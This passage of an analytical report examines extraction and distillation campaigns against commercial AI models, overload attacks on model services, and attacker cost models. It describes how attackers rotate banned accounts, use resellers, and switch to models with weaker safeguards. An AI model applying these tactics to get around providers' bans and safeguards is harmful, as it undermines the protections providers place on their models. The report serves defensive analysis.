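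In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, after some subscribers had run it around the clock and others had shared or resold their accounts. One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage. If $20,000 of usage at list prices cost Anthropic $10,000 to serve, that was 50 times what the customer paid, an amplification factor of 50, though the customer may have meant no harm.

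Attackers who use stolen credentials for another purpose can also run up the owner's bill. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The report doesn't give the cost of that usage. On the example service, an account sending the largest requests at the full rate for three weeks would run up about $43,500 in charges.

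The evidence in these cases is thin because it comes mostly from short company statements, without the data an outsider would need to check the cause. The seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's report don't include overload. A handful of such cases isn't enough to estimate how often attackers try to overload model services. Attacks could be common even if none were published, since a provider may not recognise one or may prefer not to announce it.

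An incident report would need at least three things to distinguish an attack from real demand: the number of accounts responsible for the extra load, the lengths of their requests and answers, and how their activity compared with earlier weeks. A surge after a product launch should come from many accounts with varied requests, while in an attack like those in the load test, a small share of requests should hold a large share of the KV cache. A botnet that imitates new customers could still make an attack look like real demand.

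Extraction can also overload a service. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 2,080 a minute, which is slightly more than all the ordinary traffic of the example service at its busy level. If the requests were of typical size, they would raise that service's demand for cache from 240,000 tokens to about 490,000, exceeding the 400,000 available. Anthropic's service is far larger, so this calculation doesn't show what happened there, but a smaller provider could first notice a large extraction campaign as a capacity problem.

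The memory quota proposed for the example service wouldn't help much in such a case, because 3,500 accounts sending a total of 2,080 requests a minute would each send less than one request a minute on average. The load test should therefore include a run in which traffic doubles through thousands of small accounts. This run would also show how the service copes with a sudden rise in demand from legitimate users. The public cases suggest that preparing for such a rise is at least as important.

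### Would raising the cost be enough?

Supporters of these exercises could reply that a test doesn't have to reproduce a whole campaign to be worthwhile. It is worthwhile if it leads to changes that make extraction slower, more expensive or less useful, even if those changes don't stop every attacker.

The best public evidence for this reply is Zhipu's campaign. According to Anthropic, the company tried to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable but gave up because the safeguards degraded its attempts. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. The defence of Fable apparently worked, so a red team that tested only Fable would record a success, even though Zhipu continued on other models, including another of Anthropic's.

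Other evidence suggests that attackers replace lost access quickly and cheaply. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Resellers charge a fraction of official prices, according to SecureWorld's report on the advisory, so the list price may overstate what extraction costs.

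A provider can make the argument testable by estimating the attacker's cost per useful answer:

$$c = \frac{p + s\,a/n}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the price of a request, $a$ is the cost of replacing a banned account, $n$ is the number of requests an account makes before the ban, $s$ is the share of the replacement cost that the extractor pays, and $q$ is the share of requests that yield a useful answer.

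Suppose a typical request costs $0.0022, replacing an account costs $10 and half the answers are useful. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February average 667 per account. If an account lasts that long and the extractor pays the full replacement cost, each useful answer costs 3.4 cents. Banning accounts ten times sooner raises this to 30 cents. But if a reseller then recovers nine tenths of the replacement cost from other customers, the extractor's cost falls back to 3.4 cents. Risky Business reports that a range of users finances the reseller market, so this is a realistic concern, although nobody has published the actual figures.

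Even a large increase in cost might not deter a well-funded company. At the example service's typical price, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $332,000, and a tenfold increase would bring that to $3.3 million. Real campaigns against leading models probably involve longer and more expensive exchanges. Whether the total deters a company depends on how it compares with the cost of getting the same improvement another way, which an exercise on one service can't measure.

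Showing that higher costs for attackers work would require several kinds of evidence. Reseller prices for the protected model should rise and stay high after a new safeguard. Planted accounts should collect fewer useful answers before a ban, and attackers should take longer to return. Other providers should not see a matching increase in attacks. Without that last result, a provider can show only that it has become a less attractive target than its competitors. This may be enough for the provider, but it does little to address the safety concern that a surrogate lacks the original's safeguards.

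#### Attempts, successes and benefits

Published totals also measure different things. OpenAI's 16,000 requests were attempts, which the company called "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI gave no success rate for them. Its later tests found success rates of 54% with the old safeguards and 0.2% with the new ones. At those rates, 16,000 attempts would yield 8,640 traces and 32 traces, respectively.

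Anthropic's exchange counts combine exchanges that served different purposes. Most of the more than 3 million exchanges that it attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected, so they don't represent 3 million stolen traces. In other cases, the company wanted only ordinary answers, so almost every exchange could count as a success.

The third quantity is how much the copied answers improve a rival model. The agencies state that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces costs, and a White House memo in April warned that it lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Neither claim shows how good the models would have been without the copied answers. Anthropic reports that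 its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This is evidence that the answers could help, but the size of the gain depends on what else the rival can do, as Javaheri and colleagues found with reinforcement learning.

A provider can train surrogates with and without its own answers, starting from models close to those its rivals have, to narrow the uncertainty about how much a rival gained by copying. Measuring the actual benefit would require retraining the rival's model without the copied answers, and only the rival has the data to do that.
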